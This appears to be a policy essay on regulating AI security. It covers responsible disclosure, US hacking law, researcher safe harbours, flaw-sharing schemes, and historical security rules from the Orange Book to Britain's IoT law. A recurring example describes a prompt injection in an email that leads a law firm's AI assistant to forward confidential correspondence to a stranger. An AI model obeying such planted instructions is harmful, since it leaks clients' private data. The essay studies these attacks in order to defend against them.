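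Publishing a flaw helps only if enough users can protect themselves in response. Suppose 1,000 firms use an assistant with an unfixable flaw, and criminals who discover it on their own will rob 20 of them this year. Publishing a working attack brings in more criminals, who would rob 60 firms if none took precautions. Firms can protect themselves by disconnecting the assistant from their most sensitive mailboxes, but more than two thirds must do so for publication to reduce robberies. Now suppose the researcher publishes the precaution without the text of the attack, and criminals would then rob only 22 firms if none responded. Publication reduces robberies if just over 9 percent of firms take the precaution. The example leaves out what firms lose by disconnecting the assistant, but it suggests that researchers should publish warnings much more freely than working attacks.

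Lohn and Hoffman were more willing to release working attacks. Security teams need them to test systems that differ from user to user, and in 2022 attacks on AI tended to fail outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from an image classifier fails if a single photograph from the wrong angle reveals the launcher. This reasoning is now much weaker for language models. Anyone can copy the text of a prompt injection into an email, and the sender loses almost nothing if the attempt fails. Once the attack is public, a developer can block that exact wording within hours, but cannot block every variation as quickly. Researchers can meet the need for testing by giving the attack privately to product makers and to customers' security staff.

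The workshop participants disagreed about how far openness should go. Many stressed that it should not mean publishing every vulnerability. They broadly agreed that people should generally know when an AI model is used on them in a high-risk setting, and many thought designers should disclose important trade-offs, such as accepting weaker security for better performance.

### Whether deceiving a model is hacking

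It is unclear whether the law allows researchers to look for flaws in AI systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act broadly prohibits getting into a computer without permission and intentionally damaging one by sending it a "program, information, code, or command". Neither prohibition fits well with giving a model a misleading picture or a cleverly worded sentence.

*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) tests the Act on invented cases. In one, the founder of a driverless-car company alters stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limit signs, and someone is hurt in a crash. In another, a shoplifter wears makeup that makes a store's facial recognition system mistake her for someone else. A prosecutor could argue that the founder sent harmful information to a computer, but the shoplifter does much the same to the camera,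 as does a traveller who wears such makeup at an airport to protect her privacy. The Act's wording does not clearly distinguish the traveller from the founder, though few people would call the traveller a hacker.

Calo and colleagues found equally good arguments the other way. They cite a man who found that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. The court did not treat this as hacking, because he had not bypassed any security measure. Someone who extracts private data from a model by asking it unexpected questions could argue that they had not bypassed one either.

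In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2018) saw little doubt that intercepting a model during download and altering the file is a crime. Poisoning a hospital's data so that patients get the wrong dose is plausibly a crime too, but it is harder to decide when ordinary messages to a chatbot that learns from its users become an attack. They thought copyright would seldom help the owner of a copied model, because it protects how a program is written, not what it does, and a copy built from a model's answers will normally have different code. A contract can forbid copying, but it binds only those who agreed to it.

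SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning's square peg* reports on a later talk by Siva Kumar, Schneier and two legal scholars. One of the scholars compared these attacks to the card game Go Fish, because the attacker asks questions instead of breaking in. According to SC Media, only poisoning would meet the Act's test of causing damage. The 2018 paper had suggested that an altered cheque that fools a bank's scanner might also meet it. Since specialists differ on this, a graduate student planning an experiment is unlikely to get a clear answer.

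The Supreme Court has since narrowed the Act. Siva Kumar and colleagues had suggested that a company's terms of service might fill some of the gaps, since some courts treated breaking them as exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held that people exceed authorised access when they take information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were allowed to obtain. This makes it harder to prosecute someone merely for breaking a chatbot's terms, although the Court left open whether a written policy alone can put part of a computer off limits.

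The stranger who steals a client's correspondence through the law firm's AI assistant would probably be breaking the anti-hacking laws. Nobody gave him permission to read it, and a prosecutor could cite the Morris ruling, since forwarding confidential mail to outsiders is unrelated to the assistant's intended function. Musser and colleagues also expected malicious attacks on AI to often be illegal under other laws. The workshop therefore recommended leaving the anti-hacking laws unchanged and letting the courts work through the cases, because a new offence of "AI hacking" would probably cover too much.

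Morris's conviction supports that advice, since a court applied an untested law to a new kind of attack without help from Congress. But a law read that broadly can also cover researchers' work. The Act has no exception for research, and Calo and colleagues wanted Congress to add one. Their proposal is compatible with the workshop's advice, which concerned new ways to punish people. The 2022 Justice Department policy now provides some of that protection, but its definition refers to security flaws, and a researcher who tests a model for racial bias may not be looking for one.

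### The 2024 copyright decision

Some researchers tried to close that gap by asking the Copyright Office for a copyright exemption that would let people bypass the technical protections on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful behaviour. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported protection for good-faith research on AI. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, following the Office's advice, refused the exemption but renewed the existing one for security research.

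The Office found that copyright law was not the main obstacle to the research. Researchers had complained that companies suspended their accounts or blocked their prompts, and an exemption from copyright law would not require a company to give anyone an account. The Office thought Congress or other agencies were better placed to deal with the problem. This reasoning is hard to fault, because a researcher who loses access to a model that runs only on its developer's servers cannot continue the work, even if the law permits it.

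### Safe harbours and developers' objections

Longpre and colleagues had addressed both obstacles earlier that year in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked developers to offer a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for reporting flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend those people's accounts for the same work. They objected that some companies offered protection but kept the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, so in a dispute a company would be judging a researcher who had embarrassed it.

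Conventional software offers a precedent in the vulnerability disclosure programme, through which an organisation invites outsiders to look for flaws. Musser and colleagues note that such a programme reduces researchers' legal risk because it gives them permission. These programmes are now common among companies. CISA has also ordered federal agencies to have them, and Dempsey suggested that it declare that the order covers AI systems too.

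Developers still have reasons to restrict testing. A researcher who checks whether a model will help make a weapon sends the same prompts as someone who wants the weapon. If developers exempted anyone who claimed to be a researcher, criminals would make the same claim. Thousands of automated test questions can look like an attempt to copy the model, and they use computing power that other customers need. A test on a live product may also expose other people's data.

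Most of these objections apply to anonymous testing. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers in advance, so that the developer would know who was using an account but would not choose who tested its system. Researchers could use test accounts containing invented emails, and the developer could limit how much testing they do. These measures would not suit amateurs with no university affiliation, and amateurs found many of the flaws of the 1990s. Such amateurs would need a fair way to appeal against a suspension.

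A promise from the developer would also cover only part of the legal risk. Someone who tests the law firm's assistant uses both the product maker's software and the developer's model, and each company has its own terms. The product maker could still threaten legal action against a researcher who had the developer's permission. A developer could prevent this by requiring companies that build on its model to offer the same protection, and legislators could do so by writing the safe harbour into law.

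### How companies share information about AI flaws now

In 2023 Musser and colleagues found no trusted forum where organisations could share information about attacks on their AI systems. The public AI Incident Database mainly collected failures and misuse, and it relied on reports that were already public. Companies therefore had little way to learn from attacks on other companies.

That has partly changed. In October 2024 MITRE opened a scheme for companies to share anonymised reports of AI incidents. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the largest AI developers, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats and flaws. That July the White House's AI Action Plan called for a national centre for sharing information on AI security.

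NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), a set of workshop slides, describes what the Forum's members share: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, threats such as signs of attempted break-ins, and dangerous capabilities of the models themselves. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting to governments, such as the reporting European law now requires of manufacturers. The slides warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, since a company that expects an investigation may share less. They also advise against deadlines too short for a proper analysis. Large developers have an interest in this advice because they would have to meet those deadlines. But the Copilot case gives it some support, since Microsoft was still finding new aspects of the flaw four months after the report.

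Developers that belong to the Forum can now warn one another about a new attack without publishing it. The makers of most assistants, and the firms that use them, are not members. If the law firm found a suspicious email in its assistant's logs, it would probably tell the product maker, which might tell the developer, which might tell its competitors. Nobody is obliged to warn the other firms that use the same assistant.

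## Whether early rules have done more good than harm

Legislators could require companies to pass on such warnings now, while companies are still working out how to handle AI flaws, or wait until those practices have settled. Both sides of this debate cite the history of computing. People who want to act early argue that security flaws become too expensive to remove once everyone has built on the systems that contain them. People who want to wait argue that legislators who regulate a technology they barely understand write bad rules, which can be as hard to remove as the flaws.

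### The internet as a warning

Bommasani and colleagues offer the internet as an example of early choices that proved very hard to undo. Engineers designed its first protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, for a small community whose members trusted one another. Early warnings included a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000. But policymakers dealt with incidents such as the Morris worm one at a time and left the underlying design alone. By the time businesses and the public had joined, too much depended on that design for anyone to replace it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "policy windows" close, and that safety should be built into AI systems while their design can still be changed.

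Email illustrates this, though they don't use it as an example. Its designers let senders put any address they liked in the "From" line, which was reasonable when most users worked at a few universities and laboratories. Engineers later devised ways to check where a message came from, but they had to add them to a system already in use. A mail server that rejected every message it couldn't check would have lost legitimate mail too. The law firm's assistant faces the same problem whenever it has to work out whether an email is really from Maria.

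Bommasani and colleagues write that they focused on "critical junctures" when regulation could have changed the outcome, but for the internet they name neither a rule nor a date. To complete their argument, they would need to name a rule that somebody had the power to adopt, that engineers of the time could have followed, and that would have prevented a large share of the later harm.

The best candidate for an early rule that would have done more good than harm is probably a requirement to encrypt and authenticate every connection, had it been adopted in January 1983, when the Pentagon switched its research network to the protocols the internet still uses. The Pentagon controlled the network and could have disconnected anyone who refused. Researchers had already published public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. But the computers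 of 1983 were slow, and nobody had shown how to issue and check keys for a whole network. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) also reports that the National Security Agency had hoped for legal restraints on cryptographic research and its publication.

Such a rule might also have prevented less than its supporters would expect. It might not have stopped the Morris worm, which exploited weaknesses in the computers themselves. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 percent of GDP a year, but they do not separate losses caused by the early protocols from those caused by badly written software or stolen passwords.

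Security requirements for the computers on the network might have prevented more than requirements for the connections between them. The Pentagon published a set of security requirements for computers in the same year.

### The Orange Book

The Pentagon wanted computers that people with different security clearances could safely share. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces part of this demand to the Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which by 1970 wanted to handle occasional secret missions on a computer that uncleared staff also used. In 1972, a panel of experts estimated that the lack of such machines cost $100 million a year. The Pentagon first paid contractors and researchers to develop them. In the late 1970s, it decided instead to publish criteria and evaluate commercial products. The criteria appeared in August 1983, in a volume with an orange cover.

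| Class | What a product had to offer | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing in particular | None |
| C1 | Users can restrict who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | Also records of who did what, and no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Labels such as "secret", enforced by the system | 28 |
| B2 | The same, with a more carefully structured design | 6 |
| B3 | A protected core simple enough to analyse thoroughly | 5 |
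| A1 | A mathematically verified design | 4 |

The most important step is from C2 to B1. At C2, the owner of a file decides who may read it. From B1 upwards, the system controls access, and a program working with secret data cannot write to a file that uncleared users can open, even if its user wants it to. The Pentagon's evaluation centre, part of the National Security Agency, expected companies to enter at C2 and move up as demand grew.

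Demand did not grow. Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, and the last attempt by a major company, Digital Equipment, ended in 1990 because too few customers wanted the product. Commercial buyers had no use for the labels, and even military users struggled with them. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried the approach on an email-like message system, the system was almost unusable. Exceptions could make such systems usable, but they undermined the guarantee. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) add in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that engineers could not in practice eliminate covert channels, which are hidden routes for leaking information, such as varying how hard a program makes the computer work.

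Companies and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. The people who wrote the criteria had worked on the subject for years and shared a vocabulary, but the evaluators came later and had to decide for themselves which "named objects" needed access controls. An early draft had listed real products as examples of each class, but the centre removed them before publication. One example, IBM's security program RACF, was supposed to be a candidate for C2 but received only a C1, apparently because it did not keep data from deleted files out of new ones.

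Companies and evaluators argued over such points in an online forum that grew to more than 2,500 entries. In 1988 one contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also demanded more design documents for the lower evaluation classes than companies had expected. Companies hired people to write these documents, mainly to satisfy the evaluators rather than to help the programmers.

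A common complaint about the Orange Book is that evaluations took so long that products were out of date by the time they were certified. Lipner gives no evaluation times, but the centre completed only 20 evaluations in its first seven years, though weak demand also kept the number down. In 1987 the government told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The busiest year was 1994, two years after that target, with 17 evaluations. If an evaluation takes two years and the company releases a new version every year, the certified version is two releases old when the certificate arrives. The buyer then has to choose between the certified version and the one with the latest repairs.

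Another weakness of the Orange Book was that its classes were explicitly for standalone computers, as Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* Bommasani and colleagues criticise the internet's designers for much the same mistake, planning around computers that worked in isolation.

The American centre evaluated only American products, so other countries set up their own schemes, and companies that sold both in the United States and in those countries had to pass two evaluations. At the end of the 1990s, governments agreed to replace their separate criteria with a single set, the Common Criteria. By 2015, 17 countries ran evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results. The change reduced duplication, but the paperwork remained at first. Meanwhile, independent researchers had begun to expose flaws in commercial products, and evaluated products resisted attack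 no better than others. In 2014, the people running the American scheme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost, and limited the scheme to testing specific features.

The Orange Book led most major companies to have their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, and the access controls and audit records that C2 required are common today. Lipner considers it an open question whether companies would have added these features anyway, and thinks the harm outweighs the good overall. He knows the subject well because he reviewed the Orange Book before publication, but he is not neutral, because he later led Microsoft's secure development programme, which tries to improve how programmers work instead of inspecting finished software.

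His evidence also bears on plans to improve AI security through government purchasing. Features that suited ordinary customers spread to everyone, while those that only the Pentagon wanted stayed in a few specialised products or disappeared. The restriction on sending mail might or might not spread, because it is cheap to build but takes away something customers like.

### Encryption weakened by law

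American export controls on encryption aimed instead to preserve the government's ability to read foreign communications. Diffie and Landau explain that the government classed encryption products as munitions. An exporter needed a separate licence naming the customer and might wait weeks or months for it.

In 1992 the National Security Agency, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a maker of encryption software, agreed on faster approval for products with keys of no more than 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A personal computer of 1992 could try all of the roughly 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys in about a month, so one could not protect a company's product plans for long. Trying every 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 5,500 years. The protection also weakened as computers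 got faster. If their speed doubled every 18 months, a search that took a month in 1992 would have taken less than a day by 2000.

The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened security inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Building a second, stronger version for the home market was expensive, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers would notice that they were getting the worse one. Many Americans therefore went without strong encryption, even though it was legal to use.

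The US government was slow to relax its limits on encryption exports. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had received security clearances, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. The panel's report noted that many critics thought earlier relaxations had lagged well behind the market. When officials eased exports of products with 56-bit keys in September 1998, customers already wanted 128-bit keys. Programmers around the world were also sharing encryption code that no single manufacturer controlled, and a bill to loosen the limits had passed five committees of the House of Representatives.

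The limits largely ended on 14 January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to businesses and individuals, usually after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments often still needed a licence, and restrictions on countries such as Iran and North Korea remained. That October, another rule with the same title removed the distinction between government and private customers for the EU and several other allies.

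The weak encryption remained in software after the law changed. In the 1990s, engineers built weak "export-grade" options into the protocols that protect web traffic, alongside the strong ones. A browser and a website agree on an option at the start of each connection. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker positioned between the two could trick them into using a weak key, even when both supported strong encryption.

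This weakness took two forms. The CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) describes a bug that made some software accept a weak key it had not requested. The other, Logjam, came from the protocol itself. A website's signed message did not record which encryption option the site had chosen, so the browser could not tell that someone had interfered. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found that 8.4 percent of the secure sites among the million most popular were open to Logjam. After a week of preparation for each of the most common settings, they could break an individual connection in about a minute.

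Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its limits before engineers drafted the protocol. But companies had 15 years after the limits ended in January 2000 to remove the weak options. The most common weak setting that Logjam exploited was added to Apache, a widely used web server program, in 2005. Removal could also be quick once people paid attention. The share of secure sites with trusted certificates that supported the weak keys behind FREAK fell from 36.7 percent on 3 March 2015 to 6.5 percent a week later.

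Progress was slower the following year with DROWN, an attack that used a still older protocol. Adrian reports that the share of secure web servers at risk fell only from 33 to 28 percent in just over three weeks. In *Attack of the Week*, Green (2016) blames the American government for forcing the protocol's designers to include 40-bit keys.

The export limits therefore support part of each side's argument. Early design choices did last, as Bommasani and colleagues warn, but engineers built in the insecurity because of an early rule.

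The policy achieved its aim for a long time. Diffie and Landau say that export controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of their fifty years. Both opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, part of the industry that wanted them relaxed, so this is a concession to the other side. Someone who highly values foreign intelligence could count those forty years as a success, but the policy harmed the people whose messages went unprotected.

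### The controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. In December 2013 its members agreed to control products for creating, operating and delivering "intrusion software", which is designed to get past a computer's defences and take its data or change what it does. They wanted to keep hacking tools from governments that would use them against their own citizens. *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools*, a 2021 legal alert, quotes the department's aim of ensuring that American companies "are not fueling authoritarian practices".

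A tool for spying on a dissident may work the same way as a tool for testing a company's defences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a draft American rule, would have required a licence to export the controlled items anywhere except Canada. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, acknowledged that these items included products for testing networks and proprietary research on vulnerabilities. It could have demanded source code from applicants, and would normally have refused licences for tools that exploited flaws still unknown to the software's maker. The bureau admitted it did not know what impact the rule would have.

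Suppose a security company in Boston finds a flaw in a German firm's mail program and writes a short program to prove it. Under the draft, the company might have needed a licence before it could send the German firm the details of the attack, and the flaw would have stayed unfixed while the company waited. It might also have needed one to discuss the details with an Indian employee in its own office, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export.

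Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that its wording was too broad and vague and would directly affect his research. He said the bureau's later explanations had not solved the problem. BSA expressed "significant concerns" on behalf of software companies in its *Comments on Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015).

The United States did not put the draft into force. In 2017 the Arrangement's members narrowed the international text and exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. The bureau published a new American rule in October 2021, with an exception that allows exports to most countries without a licence. According to Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security October 21, 2021* (2021), the bureau again asked how the controls would affect industry and the cybersecurity community.

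Even the narrower rule was complicated. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warned that the exception would help with only a narrow set of exports because it depended so heavily on the facts of each case. Mohawk Global's *Interim rule for new cybersecurity export controls delayed to March* (2022) reported that the bureau had postponed the rule's start from January to 7 March 2022. That May, more than eight years after the international agreement, the bureau changed the exception in response to comments, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

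Consultation worked well here. Rules on foreign affairs are exempt from the usual American requirement to ask for comments, so the bureau could have put the 2015 draft into force at once. It asked because it did not know what the rule would do, and researchers told it before the rule could stop their work. But consultation also delayed the new controls, and for years companies could export some hacking tools without them. It is harder to tell whether the final rule has kept such tools from repressive governments, because a buyer refused in one country can look for a seller in another.

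### Which faults AI security rules share

The three cases went wrong in different ways, so a critic who expects AI rules to fail should be able to name a fault the cases share.

| Fault | Orange Book | Encryption limits | 2015 intrusion software draft | EU rules on AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Partly, as few buyers shared it | Yes, for users' security | No | Mostly no |
| Technical detail fixed in the rule | Yes | Yes | Less so | In a few places |
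| Slow approval | Yes | Yes | Probably, if adopted | For some products |
| Vague wording | Yes, on what to do | Less so | Yes, on what it covered | Yes, mainly on what to do |

The government used the encryption limits to keep security weak, but Article 15 of the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act require makers to protect their products. The Orange Book's mistake is a closer comparison, because the Pentagon designed the book's higher security classes around needs that few other buyers had. The AI Act's duties on the most capable models similarly do little for the law firm's client.

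The AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for systemic risk, which will become outdated because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are imperfect but often necessary, and recommend a way to revise both the number and what it measures. The Commission has the power to change the Act's threshold.

The 40-bit limit was a maximum, so exporters could not easily offer the stronger protection customers needed. An outdated threshold in the AI Act would put duties on the wrong developers, but it would not force anyone to make a model less secure. An outdated minimum is also usually less harmful than an outdated maximum, because companies may exceed it. It can still waste effort, as Lipner thinks the Orange Book did by drawing researchers and companies into work on features that customers never used.

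A rule barring an email assistant from sending mail while it reads a stranger's message would also prescribe a method. The restriction might become unnecessary if someone built a model that reliably separated instructions from data. Legislators could allow for this by accepting any other method that a supplier shows is equally protective, much as the Cyber Resilience Act does when a requirement does not suit a product.

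Slow certification is less of a danger under the AI Act because most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own products, though buyers then get no independent check. Some products under the Cyber Resilience Act need an outside assessor, so a queue could form. Requiring governments to evaluate every new AI model would be riskier still, because a six-month evaluation of GPT-5 would have ended after GPT-5.1 was on sale.

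The AI Act exempts systems already on sale until their makers change the design significantly, which can also discourage updates. Buyers of Orange Book products faced a similar choice between an officially approved version and a newer one.

Vague wording is the clearest fault that the EU's rules share with the early software rules. The 2015 draft was vague about what it covered, so it threatened people the government did not mean to restrict. Article 15 is vague about how much security a maker must provide. A similar problem arose in the dispute over "named objects", when the evaluators ended up deciding what the Orange Book required. For Article 15, the people drafting the harmonised standard will make many of those decisions, and national authorities will make the rest. If they publish worked examples of products that pass and fail, they can avoid repeating the centre's decision to remove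 its worked examples.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts flaws that researchers find in good faith from its duty to report, which avoids the worst part of the US Commerce Department's 2015 draft. China's proposed standard for agents may have more trouble with scope, since critics complain that nobody has clearly defined "agent". The US General Services Administration took seven months to narrow its contract clause and put it into effect, though it was changing only its own purchasing terms, while the Commerce Department took more than six years to get from its draft to a new rule on intrusion software.

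### The choice of cases

These three cases don't show that early rules usually fail. All are at least partly American, all involve defence, intelligence or foreign policy, and people remember them largely because they went wrong. Suppose five of 20 early security rules had failed, and historians wrote about four of the failures and three of the successes. A reader would find failures in four of seven cases, or 57 percent, although the true rate was 25 percent.

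Diffie and Landau mention an early rule that looks much better than the 40-bit limit, and that a critic of early rules could easily leave out. In 1977 the American government adopted the Data Encryption Standard and required agencies to use it for sensitive but unclassified information. Like the 40-bit limit, the standard fixed a technical detail that would become outdated: its key was 56 bits long, and by the late 1990s customers wanted something stronger. But it gave agencies a common way to protect information, and together with public-key cryptography it set off a wave of public research.

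People who favour early action can also select cases that support their view. Bommasani and colleagues discuss the tobacco and oil industries at length, where companies knew of risks and misled the public. They say they are not suggesting that AI companies have the same motives, and they add shorter examples of regulation that worked, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts. They do not examine an early computer security rule that failed. A fairer test would list the early rules before anyone looked at the results, then compare the technologies they covered with similar ones that nobody regulated. The list should include rules for connected devices, since these bind the makers of ordinary consumer goods.

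Even a well-chosen case may not carry over to AI. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers can test AI systems in isolation and have more control over how people use them than the internet's designers had. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also replace it for every customer at once, whereas the operators of many thousands of websites had to act to remove export-grade encryption. The risk of lasting insecurity is therefore greater for models that people download. It is probably greatest for the protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another, because many companies have to support the same protocol and none can change it alone.

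For the email assistant, advocates of early rules can now supply the step missing from the internet argument. They can propose the restriction on sending mail, which could have been made a rule at any time since December 2025, when Britain's NCSC recommended it. The EU could impose it on products sold in its market, and makers could comply with ordinary software. It would have prevented the theft in the law firm example, though not a false summary. Nobody has yet named a rule for the CV-ranking program that would keep it both useful and secure.

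## Whether voluntary codes, reporting duties or liability make suppliers improve security

Britain's law on connected devices is an early example of security regulation. It binds the makers of ordinary goods such as doorbells, cameras and baby monitors, and the government tried a voluntary code first. Researchers have checked every year since 2018 how many manufacturers follow one of the code's main recommendations, so adoption can be compared before and after the law.

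### From the Mirai attack to a British law

The October 2016 attack that preceded Schneier's warning to Congress that year used a program called Mirai. At its peak, Mirai controlled hundreds of thousands of devices. It took them over by trying about 60 factory-set combinations of username and password. The owners seldom noticed, because their devices kept working.

The British government began a review that December. It published a draft of a voluntary code of practice in March 2018 and the final version, with 13 guidelines for manufacturers, in October. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European standard in June 2020, both also voluntary.

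In January 2020 the government concluded that the voluntary approach had fallen short. *Government response to the Regulatory proposals for consumer Internet of Things (IoT)* (DCMS, 2020) reports that more than 90 percent of 331 manufacturers lacked an adequate system for handling reports of flaws. That figure dates from 2018, the year of the code, so it is a starting point rather than a measure of how manufacturers responded. The evidence about buyers was better. In a survey of 6,482 consumers, security ranked third among the information they considered most important when choosing a device. Of those who left it out of their top four, 72 percent said they expected devices on sale to be secure already. People who assume this have no reason to pay more for a careful manufacturer's product.

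The government had considered requiring shops to sell only devices with a security label. Some respondents to its consultation objected that a printed label could not reflect newly discovered flaws, and that it left consumers to judge security. The government decided to make three of the 13 guidelines compulsory and to add others later.

DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for the science and technology department that took over the work, describes what followed. Ministers introduced a bill in November 2021. It became law in December 2022, and they adopted the detailed rules in September 2023. Since 29 April 2024, manufacturers have had to give each device a unique password that is hard to guess, or let the user set one. They must also publish a contact for reporting flaws, say how soon people who report them will get a reply, and state how long the device will receive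 security updates. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, plus up to £20,000 a day if the breach continues.

An enforceable duty took effect seven and a half years, or 90 months, after Mirai. Recognition took 17 months, up to the draft code, the decision took 66, and application took seven. Prompt injection has been stuck at the decision stage since November 2023.

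### How many manufacturers accept reports of flaws

Copper Horse, a British security company, produces the yearly count. The researchers go through the best-seller lists of large retailers around the world, note who makes the popular devices, and look on each maker's website for a way to report a flaw (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*). David Rogers, who runs the company, drafted the British code and so has an interest in its success, but the company publishes its data for others to check.

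| Year | Manufacturers with a disclosure policy | British policy that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | Voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | Consultation on a law |
| 2020 | 18.9% | Government decides to legislate |
| 2021 | 21.6% | Bill introduced |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Act passed |
| 2023 | 24.0%, in a larger sample | Detailed rules adopted |
| 2024 | 35.6% | Rules take effect in April |
| 2025 | 40.5% (199 of 491) | Rules in force all year |

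The dip in 2023 came from a change in the sample. Neve and Rogers (2024) explain in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy (VDP) Usage in Global Consumer IoT* that the researchers had expanded the sample from 332 manufacturers to 446, and the added manufacturers were less likely to have a policy.

This break makes the law's effect hard to judge. Between 2018 and 2022 the share rose by about 4.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have reached 40.2 percent in 2025, almost exactly the real figure, and the law would appear to have had no effect. But in the wider sample the share rose by 8.3 points a year from 2023 to 2025, nearly twice as fast. Starting from 2023 is fairer because most of the companies are the same, though two years is a short period. The earlier rise may not have been purely voluntary, since manufacturers had known from January 2020 that a law was coming.

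The contents of the policies are better evidence. British law requires a manufacturer to say when a researcher will hear back. The number of manufacturers whose policy included some kind of timetable rose from 42 in 2023 to 136 in 2025, while the number with a policy but no timetable barely changed, from 65 to 63. All the net growth therefore came from policies with the feature that British law requires. Panesar and colleagues also found that some of the new policies mention the law by name or sit in the legal section of the company's website.

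A comparison between countries is less clear. The researchers also check the makers of popular devices at particular shops.

| Popular brands with a disclosure policy, by location of shop | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 56% | 73% | 86% |
| EU | 57% | 61% | 78% |
| United States | 38% | 45% | 77% |

In the year the law took effect, the share rose by 17 percentage points in British shops, 5 in the EU and 7 in the United States. A year later the American share jumped by 32 points without any such law. Part of that jump may come from a change in method. In 2025 the researchers looked at no more than 15 brands per shop, down from 29 at Walmart the year before, and the best-selling brands may be more likely to have a policy. Manufacturers also sell the same devices in many countries, so a web page written to satisfy British law counts towards the American share too.

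DSIT studied manufacturers' compliance just before the deadline, more than five years after the code. Of the manufacturers surveyed, 58 percent had a public contact for reporting flaws in all their products, 52 percent met the password rule and 27 percent stated how long they would supply updates. At least 85 percent expected to comply with each rule by the deadline. But only 33 of 394 manufacturers took part, and some of the others declined because they feared the consequences of admitting they did not comply. When the researchers looked for public evidence from 70 companies, they found a contact for reporting flaws at only about a third.

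These figures suggest that the law sped up a change that had already begun. They do not mean that 60 percent of manufacturers are breaking the law, since the sample is global and some of the companies may not sell in Britain. Fear of punishment may have played only a small part in the change. The *Delivery Report 2025/26* from the Office for Product Safety and Standards names the office as the law's enforcer. Its list of enforcement actions from October 2025 to March 2026 has headings for construction products and product safety but none for device security.

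Panesar and colleagues treat a missing policy as a warning sign about a company's security, but a company that publishes one on its website may still neglect the reports it receives. The exercise-bike maker Peloton met the recommended response times for only 11 percent of reports on the platform it uses. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but the link no longer worked by 2025.

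Of 48 makers of connected devices for businesses, 44 had a disclosure policy, although the British law covers only consumer products. Business customers often employ people who know what to ask a supplier, so they may have obtained these policies through purchasing, while consumers needed a law. The law firm is also a business customer, but it cannot easily test an AI assistant.

### Britain's code for AI security

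Britain seems to be following the same path with AI. According to an expert comment in RUSI's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026), British cyber policy usually moves from consultation to research, then a code of practice, a voluntary pledge and finally regulation.

From May to August 2024, the government consulted on a voluntary code that it planned to take to a standards body as the basis for a global standard. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about this plan, 80 percent agreed and 11 percent disagreed. The government cited that support when it declined to make the code mandatory, but it had asked only whether respondents agreed with the plan, not whether they preferred it to a law. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62 percent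 expected the code to affect them financially, though very few gave figures.

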